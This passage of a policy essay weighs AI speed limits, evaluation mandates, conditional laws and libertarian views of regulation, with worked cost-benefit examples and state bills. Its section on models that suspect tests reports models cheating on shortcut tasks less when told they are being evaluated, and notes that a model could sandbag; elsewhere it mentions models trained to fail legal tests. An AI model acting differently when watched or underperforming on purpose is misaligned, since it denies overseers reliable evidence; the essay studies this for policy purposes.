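The loss could be smaller for several reasons. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might reduce overall speed only slightly. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei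 answers that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

These points are more reassuring about a delay of months than one of years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. So someone who supports a delay of years has to rely on a forecast about diplomacy, unlike someone who supports a 60-day wait.

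### Paying to wait

Suppose a new technology would be worth 100 if it is safe, but would do 400 of permanent harm if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 10%. Launching it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50,

so a launch looks like a good bet. But suppose that a year's wait would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and would reduce its benefits from 100 to 95. Society could then launch it only if it proved safe, which is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Waiting is better by 35.5, even though launching was a good bet. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

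The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If society could withdraw a dangerous technology after a year and suffer a harm of only 10, launching immediately would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, which is better than waiting.

Giving up the technology for good makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 20%. Waiting a year has option value, because people can still use the technology later, so it makes sense if that chance is above about 1.2%. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can therefore agree to wait, as long as none of them is almost certain that it is safe.

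Waiting is worthwhile only if they expect to learn something. If they learned nothing during the year and launched anyway, the launch would be worth 45.5, less than the original 50. With a 10% chance of danger, they need at least an 11% chance of learning the answer by waiting.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and some industries can't abandon it after a disaster. They find that industries should adopt it slowly at first and faster later if no disaster happens. They also find that faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, if the damage would be large and grow with the technology's productivity.

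AI deployment is partly reversible. A company can switch off a harmful model, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, or make competitors forget a method. Some losses from waiting are also permanent. If a delayed AI would have cured a disease, waiting preserves no options for the patients who die in the meantime. The case for waiting holds only if the possible harm from AI is much larger than these losses, or much more likely than most people think.

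Some people want to slow AI development without expecting any particular disaster. Leicht mentions cyberdefenders, who may still be dealing with one generation of models when the next appears, and legislators, who may take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to build a new model. He adds that even people who want rapid AI progress might prefer a moderate speed limit now, because frightened politicians might otherwise shut down a lab or take over the industry. This last argument also depends on a forecast of how politicians will react.

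### The best worst-case guarantee

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits*, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, as time passes and side effects appear. Researchers learned much of what they know about AI agents that break out of test environments by building agents capable of it. Scaling up risks harm that people can't undo, while waiting postpones the benefits.

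Koh and Sanguanmoo imagine a regulator and a company with a technology that is either good or bad for society. In each period the company decides how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it keeps more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how much it likes risk, so she wants the rule that does best in the worst case.

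The regulator can find that rule by asking what she would do if she ran the technology herself, using only her own information. The level she would choose for each date becomes the legal maximum. The company may go slower, and it pays nothing while it stays below the maximum. The economists call this an adaptive speed limit because the maximum responds to what the regulator learns. It rises faster after good news and may not rise at all after bad news.

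They prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee. Part of the reason is that the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can beat the choice she would make herself.

It is harder to show that the speed limit always does at least as well. Suppose the regulator lets the technology reach level 3 this year, and the company stops at level 2. The company is more eager to scale than society is, so if it holds back, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important soon. Society would want to hold back for the same reason. Under a speed limit, the company's private knowledge can therefore improve the outcome and, on average, can't worsen it.

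The second theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to her rule. Other rules initially offer the same guarantee as the adaptive speed limit, such as one that lets the company pay less if it continues towards the limit. But if the company stops short, the regulator will want to remove that incentive, because stopping is usually a sign that society should stop too. A company that expects her to change the rule may adjust its behaviour to influence the new one. Among the rules with the best initial guarantee, the plain adaptive speed limit is the only one she never has reason to replace, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

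The theorems cover uncertainty about what companies know and want, but the regulator still has to estimate the danger. She starts with a probability that the technology is bad and a view of how much harm it would do, and both affect how fast she would go if she were in charge. A regulator who thinks the chance is 0.1% will set a much looser limit than one who thinks it is 10%, and both limits will be "robust" in the economists' sense. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them remain open questions.

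Amodei's waiting period is a kind of speed limit, and an agency could adjust it. But the theorems don't favour 60 days over 14 days or two years. They also assume that someone can measure how far the technology has advanced, and algorithmic progress makes that hard to do with compute thresholds.

### How a tax could go wrong

Jones asked whether governments should tax the chips that train AI. A tax is appealing because, unlike a hard limit, it would let companies that expect large benefits pay and continue, while those that expect small benefits would stop.

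A tax on each additional unit of research works badly when the company's optimism is the problem. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) compares a hard quota on research with other rules, including this tax, and looks for the pattern of learning that would harm society most under the tax. In that pattern, the company learns nothing at first. Then each step that passes without a disaster makes it slightly more confident, just enough to pay the tax and take another. A regulator with the same beliefs would stop, because she cares more about the harm. The company continues until the disaster happens, and there is no limit to how bad the result can be for society.

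This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and enormous. Each month without harm is evidence of safety, but it may be weak evidence, and a company with a lot to gain needs very little encouragement to continue. Under a quota, the company has to stop at the limit, however optimistic it is. Below the quota, it pays no tax on further research, so it can continue and still stop early if it discovers a danger.

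The comparison is between the worst cases under a tax and a quota. If the regulator has a good idea of what companies believe, a tax may do better on average, and its revenue could fund safety research. The quota is better for a regulator who suspects that companies know things she doesn't and will gamble with other people's safety. Her suspicion is also a prediction, but it requires much less knowledge than setting the right tax.

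### Promising both safety and speed

Supporters of pacing often promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay will be short enough to keep rivals behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

Gan's example covers the period between two milestones, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. A rival would need a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgement, not measurement. The 75% is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers.

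The lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research lowers the danger of every later model. Gan sets a ceiling of about 5% on the monthly risk from the whole industry. Without safety research, the final model would exceed that ceiling by a factor of about 57, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

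A rule that works also has to leave some compute for development. Gan's solution is for the lab to put all its compute into safety research for a year and then catch up on development. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. The lab can keep both promises this way as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any rule would work.

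At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a government holding to that. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%. Customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value, and the risk would still be 8%.

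Gan's assumption about the productivity of safety research is a guess based on another guess. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of risk limits could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce such a fall, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. He also assumes that lessons from early models keep their full value for later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, his plan would need safety research to be more productive than he assumes. Amodei's claim that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models would, if true, support both assumptions, but Gan rightly says that a regulator can't get a number from it.

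If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. In the model, some of the risk comes from each advance and some from each month that a dangerous AI is in use. A slower lab makes the same advances but spends more months with dangerous AIs. In the scenario, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use older AIs would raise it by 16.8 points.

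The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. Even if safety research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing and the lab later moves faster through the most dangerous stages. After about month 13, the same pause raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster adds no danger of its own, but the AI Futures Project fears that compute left idle during a slowdown could cause a dangerous burst of progress afterwards.

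Gan's two thresholds, 0.57 and 0.69, stay the same when he reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion. Someone who becomes less worried about AI therefore has no reason to change her mind about whether a regulator can keep both promises, though she may well reconsider whether they are worth 30 months without AI services.

Robust rules need fewer predictions than a full cost-benefit case, but they still need some. A regulator can set a speed limit without knowing what companies have discovered, and the value of keeping options open can justify a delay even when the chance of catastrophe is fairly low. She still has to expect that the limit will slow companies down, that rivals will stay behind and that researchers will use the time well. If any of these expectations is wrong, the case for the limit fails, even if AI is as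 dangerous as she feared. Both she and her opponents have to guess how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, because nobody has measured it yet.

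## Mandatory evaluations and laws that change with the evidence

A compute cap applies whether or not the forecast behind it is right, and it may provide little evidence about whether it was needed. A mandatory evaluation does produce evidence about the forecasts that its supporters and opponents dispute. Not knowing whom to believe can therefore be a good reason for a legislator to vote to require evaluations.

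Test results help only if someone acts differently because of them. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, and this gain can easily be zero.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that 10% of new AI models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and holding back any model deprives people of 20 units of benefit. Without a test, a regulator can't tell which models are dangerous. The expected harm from releasing one is 10% × 100 = 10, which is less than the 20 lost by holding it back, so she lets companies release them all.

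Now she has a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of every 100 models, 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe, so the test flags nine of each. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would have an expected cost of 50. Holding it back costs 20, so she holds back all 18 flagged models, at a cost of 360. The one dangerous model that passes costs another 100, which brings the total to 460, or 4.6 per model. Releasing everything costs 10 per model, so the test saves 5.4 per model and is worth requiring if running it costs less than that.

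The same test would be useless if only 1% of models were dangerous, because the results wouldn't change the regulator's decision. Of every 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. A flagged model would have only a one-in-twelve chance of being dangerous, and the expected loss from releasing it would be 8.3. That is still less than 20, so the regulator would release the flagged models too.

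A poor test helps little even when dangerous models are common. If 10% of models are dangerous and the test catches only 30% of those, it flags three dangerous models and nine safe ones in every 100. Holding back those 12 causes a loss of 240, and the seven dangerous models that pass cause a loss of 700. The average loss is 9.4 per model, only 0.6 less than with no test. If testing a model adds a loss of 1, perhaps because it delays the release, the accurate test is worth requiring but the poor one isn't.

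The table shows how the value of the accurate test changes with the forecast.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Cost without a test | Cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | Release | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 20% | Either | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 50% | Hold back | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | Hold back | 20 | 20 | 0 |

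The test is worth most at 20%, where the regulator would otherwise have no reason to prefer releasing a model over holding it back. It is worth nothing below about 2.7%, where she would release every model whatever the result, or above about 69%, where she would hold every model back. So the case for testing can fail because AI comes to look either much safer or much more dangerous. Between those limits, a forecast can change a lot without changing whether the test is worthwhile. Someone who lowers her estimate from 20% to 5% should still want the test if it is cheap.

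### Why disagreement can help

Suppose two legislators disagree about how many new AI models are dangerous. He thinks 5% are, and she thinks 50% are. Without a test, he wants companies to release all of them and she wants to stop them all. With the accurate test, they agree on what to do with every model. A flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous by his estimate and 90% by hers, so both would hold it back. A model that passes has a 0.6% chance by his estimate and 10% by hers, so both would release it. They can vote for the same law while still disagreeing about how many models are dangerous, and each expects to gain from it.

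A colleague who puts the danger at 1% would still vote against the testing law. On her forecast, nearly all the flagged models would be safe, and holding them back would raise the average loss from 1 to about 2.3. But she would vote for the law if an improved test wrongly flagged only 1% of safe models, because the average loss would then fall to about 0.5. People who want a testing law to pass may gain more support by reducing false alarms than by arguing about the size of the danger.

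Disagreement adds more value when a regulator tests many models, because the results can show who was right. Suppose she gives equal weight to two experts, one who thinks 1% of models are dangerous and one who thinks 19% are. Her estimate for the next model is then 10%. The accurate test would flag about 11% of models if the first expert is right and about 25% if the second is. If it flags five of the first 20, that result is about five times as likely if the second expert is right, so her confidence in him should rise from 50% to 83%. She can use this when deciding about later models, and about a cap. If both experts had known from the start that the figure was 10%, she would have learned nothing from the tests about how common dangerous models are.

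This assumes she knows how accurate the test is. If she doesn't, a large number of flags may mean only that the test is inaccurate.

### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to make leading AI companies submit their models to independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. No US state has such a requirement yet. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt AI development.

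The provision may never take effect. It is in Section 164 of an economic development bill, but the House passed its own version, 148–2, without any rules for frontier AI. Six legislators have been negotiating over the two versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that unfinished bills expire when the session ends on 5 January 2027. In early December one of the chief negotiators was optimistic, while another said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference.

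The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered during the debate, sets out how the evaluations would work. The evaluators would get unredacted documents and access to the company's most capable frontier models, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. They would assess each kind of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would also review the company's own risk report and state whether they disagreed with it. The company could pay them, but the amount could not depend on their findings. Within 30 days of delivering their report to the company, they would publish it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

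The committee's earlier text in the Massachusetts Legislature defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have contributed to it in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The duty to hire evaluators would apply to companies with revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

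Illinois already requires an outside audit, but only once a year and mainly to check that a company follows its own safety guidelines, so a company with weak guidelines could pass. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois. Anthropic backs the Massachusetts proposal, putting it at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

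OpenAI's main complaint is that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers fear. Such a delay would be harmful, but the amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The reviews could cause delays only indirectly, for instance by taking up engineers' time or by making a company reluctant to launch a model just before an unfavorable report. Letting companies release models without waiting also weakens the proposal as a safety measure. A model released the day after one evaluation could be on sale for about five months before the public could read the next evaluation.

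The state's inability to act on a bad result matters more. In the worked example, the test saves money only because the regulator holds back the flagged models. In Massachusetts, the company would decide whether to hold them back. Suppose a dangerous model costs society 100, of which the company bears only 10, while holding the model back costs 20, all of which the company bears. The company would then release a model it knew to be dangerous, and the test would save nothing.

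Publication could change that calculation, because customers might leave, victims might use the report in court, or legislators might pass a stricter law. The case for the Massachusetts provision therefore depends on predictions about both AI and how people respond to bad news. But a law that can't stop a release does less damage if the evaluators are wrong.

### Checking what companies report

California relies more on the companies. Its law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A developer can comply without using outside evaluators.

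*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies verify what the companies claim.

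Verification is the less developed half. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They think the law is a critical first step and that more should follow.

ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, is less patient in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because an official who has only a company's own account can easily see that a report is missing but would struggle to see that a report leaves out a worrying result. ARI also cites California's expert report on frontier AI, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding of a danger.

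Selective reporting makes a good test less valuable. If companies disclosed only a third of the flags in the worked example, and officials acted on those, the accurate test would save 1.8 per model instead of 5.4. A company could have this effect without falsifying anything, by running several versions of a test and publishing the one it considered most representative.

When Illinois was considering its law, NetChoice and two other trade groups objected that compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* finds the argument weak. Auditors are scarce partly because few people will set up an auditing firm before anyone has to hire one. But the Massachusetts timetable gives the objection some force. The attorney general would have a year to plan how to set standards for evaluators, help fund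 them and perhaps license them, while the duty to hire them could begin on 1 January 2027. The first evaluators might therefore have to start work before anyone had decided what qualifications they need.

### When a model suspects a test

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write code that breaks into a network. Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, such as whether it cheats or disobeys when it has the chance. A model that detects an alignment evaluation might behave well only until the evaluation ends.

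But a model can also suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, so it matters how much the suspicion changes its behavior. Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. The audit linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

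One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on by taking a shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

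If a test's accuracy fell by the same proportion, it would catch 19% of dangerous models instead of 90%. If 10% of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have only a 17% chance of being dangerous. The regulator would still release it, so the test would be worthless.

Real evaluators would be less helpless, because they can run a model many times. If a behavior appears in 7% of runs, there is about a 77% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs. Evaluators can also disguise tests as ordinary work or monitor the model in real use. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening. Test awareness probably affects tests of ability less than tests of conduct, although a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose.

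Passing a poor test should reassure people very little. A pass on the accurate test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%, but a pass on the test that catches 30% lowers it only to 8%. An official who treats both passes as proof of safety, and therefore drops other precautions, could leave people worse off than if nobody had run a test.

### Writing conditions into a law

A law can also specify in advance what happens if the evidence changes. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes unconditional from conditional pacing. Under unconditional pacing, a government applies the same limit throughout, such as a 10% cap on the compute a company may use for AI research. Under conditional pacing, the limit applies only under certain conditions, such as a bad risk assessment or a model with a particular ability.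 A company might therefore have to slow down while its rival doesn't, or slow down one week but not the next. Lifland's intermediate category is "quasi-conditional" pacing, in which officials adjust the limit as they see fit without announcing their criteria beforehand.

The worked example shows why a law with a good condition is attractive. Banning every release leads to a loss of 20 per model and allowing every release leads to a loss of 10, but holding back only the flagged models reduces the loss to 4.6.

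Legislators can build in such flexibility in several ways. A capability trigger imposes a duty once a model can do something specified. For instance, a developer might have to guard a model's weights more closely once the model can break into well-defended networks unaided. An adjustable threshold is a number that an agency can change without a new statute. A review date requires someone to reconsider the law by a certain time, but the law stays in force if they do nothing. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends the law unless the legislature renews it.

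Fixed thresholds in a law can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that DeepSeek released R1 a few months after the veto, and apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind it. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much sooner.

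The Massachusetts text uses the same compute threshold as SB 53, which some of the most capable models of 2026 already seem to fall below. The attorney general would recommend changes to the definition every year, but only the legislature could make them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

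### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock propose a flexible strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their secrets and hire far more experts. Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that AI developed within ten years will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also assume that nobody can say what its dangers and benefits will be, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that capable institutions take years to build.

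Their strategy doesn't depend on a precise estimate of risk. A legislator who lowered her estimate of the chance of transformative AI from 50% to 10% would still have reason to hire the experts. If progress stalled, most of the preparation would be redundant, but the loss would mainly be public money. Winter and Bullock consider one proposed federal reporting rule a very light burden because it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

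They go too far when they conclude that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. They argue that so much is at stake that a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be worth a thousand times its cost. Whether it is depends on how much good the policy does in the other 5% of cases. In Jones's model, too, even high stakes don't justify spending if the money reduces the risk too little. The argument works much better for cheap measures with an obvious use, such as reporting rules.

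Winter and Bullock think the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends on an unstated forecast that AI won't become very powerful. Hardly anyone would defend a free market in nuclear weapons, and an AI with comparable military uses would need some regulation too. On this view, even opponents of regulation should want good evidence about what AI can do.

### Trouble with triggers

Conditional laws make it easier to correct mistakes and to reach agreement. If a legislator thinks there is only a 5% chance that any model will meet a condition, she expects a twentieth of the burden she would expect from a limit that was certain to apply. She may accept the limit in exchange for something else, or to show that she is sincere. Her opponent, who expects the limit to apply within a year, gets a law that will already be in place when a model meets the condition. Their bargain works only if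 both trust the test used to decide whether a model has done so.

A conditional law gives everyone a reason to fight over the test that triggers it. New York legislators passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations that, according to NYU Stern, the industry heavily influenced. Winter and Bullock suspect that SB 1047's $100 million threshold, which replaced a definition that regulators could update more easily, was meant to reassure start-ups. A lobbyist who can't defeat a conditional law may be able to get its trigger set so high that it never applies, which voters are less likely to notice than the law's defeat.

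A trigger also gives people an incentive to skew their forecasts. Caplan's complaint that people who argue from results exaggerate them applies to both sides. A company whose model is near a threshold has a reason to judge it less capable, and a campaigner has a reason to judge it more capable. Companies might also train a model to do badly on the test written into the law. Independent evaluators help if neither side can choose them or end their contracts.

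The greatest danger is acting too late. A capability trigger gives useful warning only if the ability appears some time before the harm and officials recognize it. Winter and Bullock give two examples of people who failed to take a fast-growing trend seriously. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than flu, and the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. An official waiting for unmistakable evidence about AI could make the same mistake, and if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, a conditional law will have done nothing to prevent it.

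Officials also need a way to enforce the limit before the condition holds. A company told to stop training a model could continue on chips that inspectors don't know about. So Lifland thinks nearly every pacing proposal requires outside auditors to verify how much compute each company has and what it is for.

A conditional limit therefore has drawbacks even when its condition isn't met. Someone has to pay the auditors and keep their records secure, and officials could abuse the access that inspection gives them. These drawbacks are much smaller than those of a pause, but even a legislator who expects the condition never to be met would have to consider them.

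### Whether temporary rules end

Expiry clauses are meant to keep a law from outlasting the forecast that justified it, and some laws do end this way. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It let the ban lapse in 2004, when researchers still couldn't say confidently how much it had reduced gun deaths.

Temporary powers can also become permanent. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because legislators couldn't agree on a renewal. But the expiry date did force Congress to debate the provisions, and some members may have voted for the act in 2001 only because they expected that debate.

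Such cases show that either outcome is possible, but not how often each happens. They also suggest that politics matters at least as much as evidence. In AI policy, for example, the Biden administration proposed the light reporting rule that Winter and Bullock praise. After President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, the government abandoned the rule without having to show that the reports would be useless.

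Reviews have a weaker record of changing rules. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that reviews required by law most often led to no change, and that agencies acted more often after reviews they had chosen to do. Some of the unchanged rules were probably working well, but an agency required to review its own rule may not look very hard for faults. Massachusetts would rely on a yearly report from the attorney general who enforces the law, and the committee's text has no expiry date for the AI rules.

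An expiry clause has the opposite fault, because it can end a useful law when legislators fail to act. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the supporters of an expiring AI law couldn't count on renewing it, however good the evidence. Winter and Bullock make a related point about a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. They think Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it if it had passed, even if AI had become much more dangerous in the meantime.

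The choice between a review and an expiry date should depend on whether it would be worse to keep the law too long or to end it too soon. An outdated reporting duty wastes some staff time, but without the duty officials could miss the first signs of a serious danger, so a review is probably enough. A pause on all advanced development does far more harm each year that it continues unnecessarily. It also gives officials a great deal of power, and people who benefit from the pause will want to keep it. A legislator who votes for a pause therefore has a much stronger reason to insist on an expiry date, along with a published test that would let development resume sooner.

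## The costs of state power, and libertarians who accept AI regulation

A pause gives officials control over an industry, and libertarians have long argued that officials misuse much smaller powers. They expect *A*, the harm from misuse in the break-even formula, to be large. Some want the government to regulate AI anyway. They haven't changed their minds about government, and they judge AI laws as they judge price controls, by predicting the results.

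### When delay is the benefit

By 2023 some libertarians who feared that AI would kill everyone were calling for regulation, which puzzled people who knew their politics. Their argument starts from the familiar complaint that the side effects of regulation often do more harm than the intended effects do good. Delay is a very common side effect, because rules make it more expensive to run a business or do research. Technology then improves more slowly, and people stay poorer than they could have been.

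With almost any technology, delay is a loss. But a libertarian who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade or two will welcome it, just as someone who complains about slow courts may be glad of them when her landlord sues to evict her. The libertarian expects officials to slow AI development, and she hopes researchers will use the time well. She doesn't expect officials to design good tests or to solve alignment, the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend.

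Pointing out that governments bungle most things won't persuade a libertarian who supports AI regulation because she expects that bungling to slow AI down. A critic would have to argue that regulation would speed AI up, that researchers would waste the extra time, or that the government would do something worse than cause delay.

Her support depends heavily on her forecast. If she came to think AI was probably safe, she would again see the delay as a drawback and go back to opposing the rules. It also takes a more frightening forecast to persuade a libertarian than someone who already likes regulation. So libertarians who support AI regulation will tend to be unusually pessimistic about AI, even if libertarians in general worry no more than anyone else. Their pessimism is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

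### A case that doesn't need extinction

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and used to work in the Trump administration, is much less pessimistic. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Ball, 2026), he writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses and bans, and doubts AI will kill everyone. He makes an exception for catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, banks or power plants.

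Two of Ball's four reasons are that mass death and destruction are bad and that national defense is a large part of why states exist. The third is that a company has too little financial reason to prevent damage greater than it could pay for. Suppose someone uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts the company's value at $800 billion, so a court could bankrupt it and still leave most of the damage unpaid. A precaution that lowered the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society but at most $800 million to the company's owners, so they would refuse to pay $2 billion for it.

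One of Ball's readers replied that markets would push AI companies to be safer anyway, by giving safer ones cheaper capital and insurance. That should help with moderate harms. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and insurers cap what they will pay, so neither has much reason to care whether an attack costs $2 trillion or $5 trillion.

Ball's last reason, which he thinks may matter most, is that national security agencies will want to control AI models once they can serve as weapons, whatever libertarians say. His great fear is that the state will keep the best AI for itself and the people it trusts. Libertarians who deny the danger, he argues, will at best delay this a little, and will have no say in the rules when it happens. He would rather create private institutions that stand between the government and the AI companies. He agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who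 wants governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that modest oversight would itself lead to political control. If the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from any company that needs its approval. One administration might set reasonable safety conditions, and a later one might use the same leverage to restrict speech. This prediction and Ball's are both about how officials behave once they notice that a technology is powerful. Both could be right, and then the details of the rules would matter more than whether there are any.

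Ball's case would still hold if AI were proven unable to cause extinction, but it would be weaker if AI turned out to help defenders more than attackers, or if the security agencies lost interest.

### What opponents expect from a ban

Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the R Street Institute expect the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to damage growth, competition, national security and free speech. They object especially to the open-ended pause, the long prison sentences and the new supervisory department. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, one of the largest private building programs since the railroads.

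They also see a contradiction in Sanders's proposals and suspect that his real aim is control. He has suggested that the government take a 50% stake in the leading AI companies and spend the returns on public programs, but a ban would shrink those returns.

The spending figure shows how large the disruption could be, but not whether the ban would be worth it. A town that cancels a dangerous dam also loses construction jobs, but cancelling it can still be the right decision. The contradiction is a real budgeting problem, though someone could want to stop the most dangerous AI and share the profits from the rest. The worry about state power is stronger, because an official who decides when a pause ends has power over every company waiting to resume.

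ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, puts more weight on what people would lose. Its president, Daniel Castro, calls the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower families' costs. This objection also depends on a forecast, and it is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a two-month delay.

### Tabarrok and Kokotajlo

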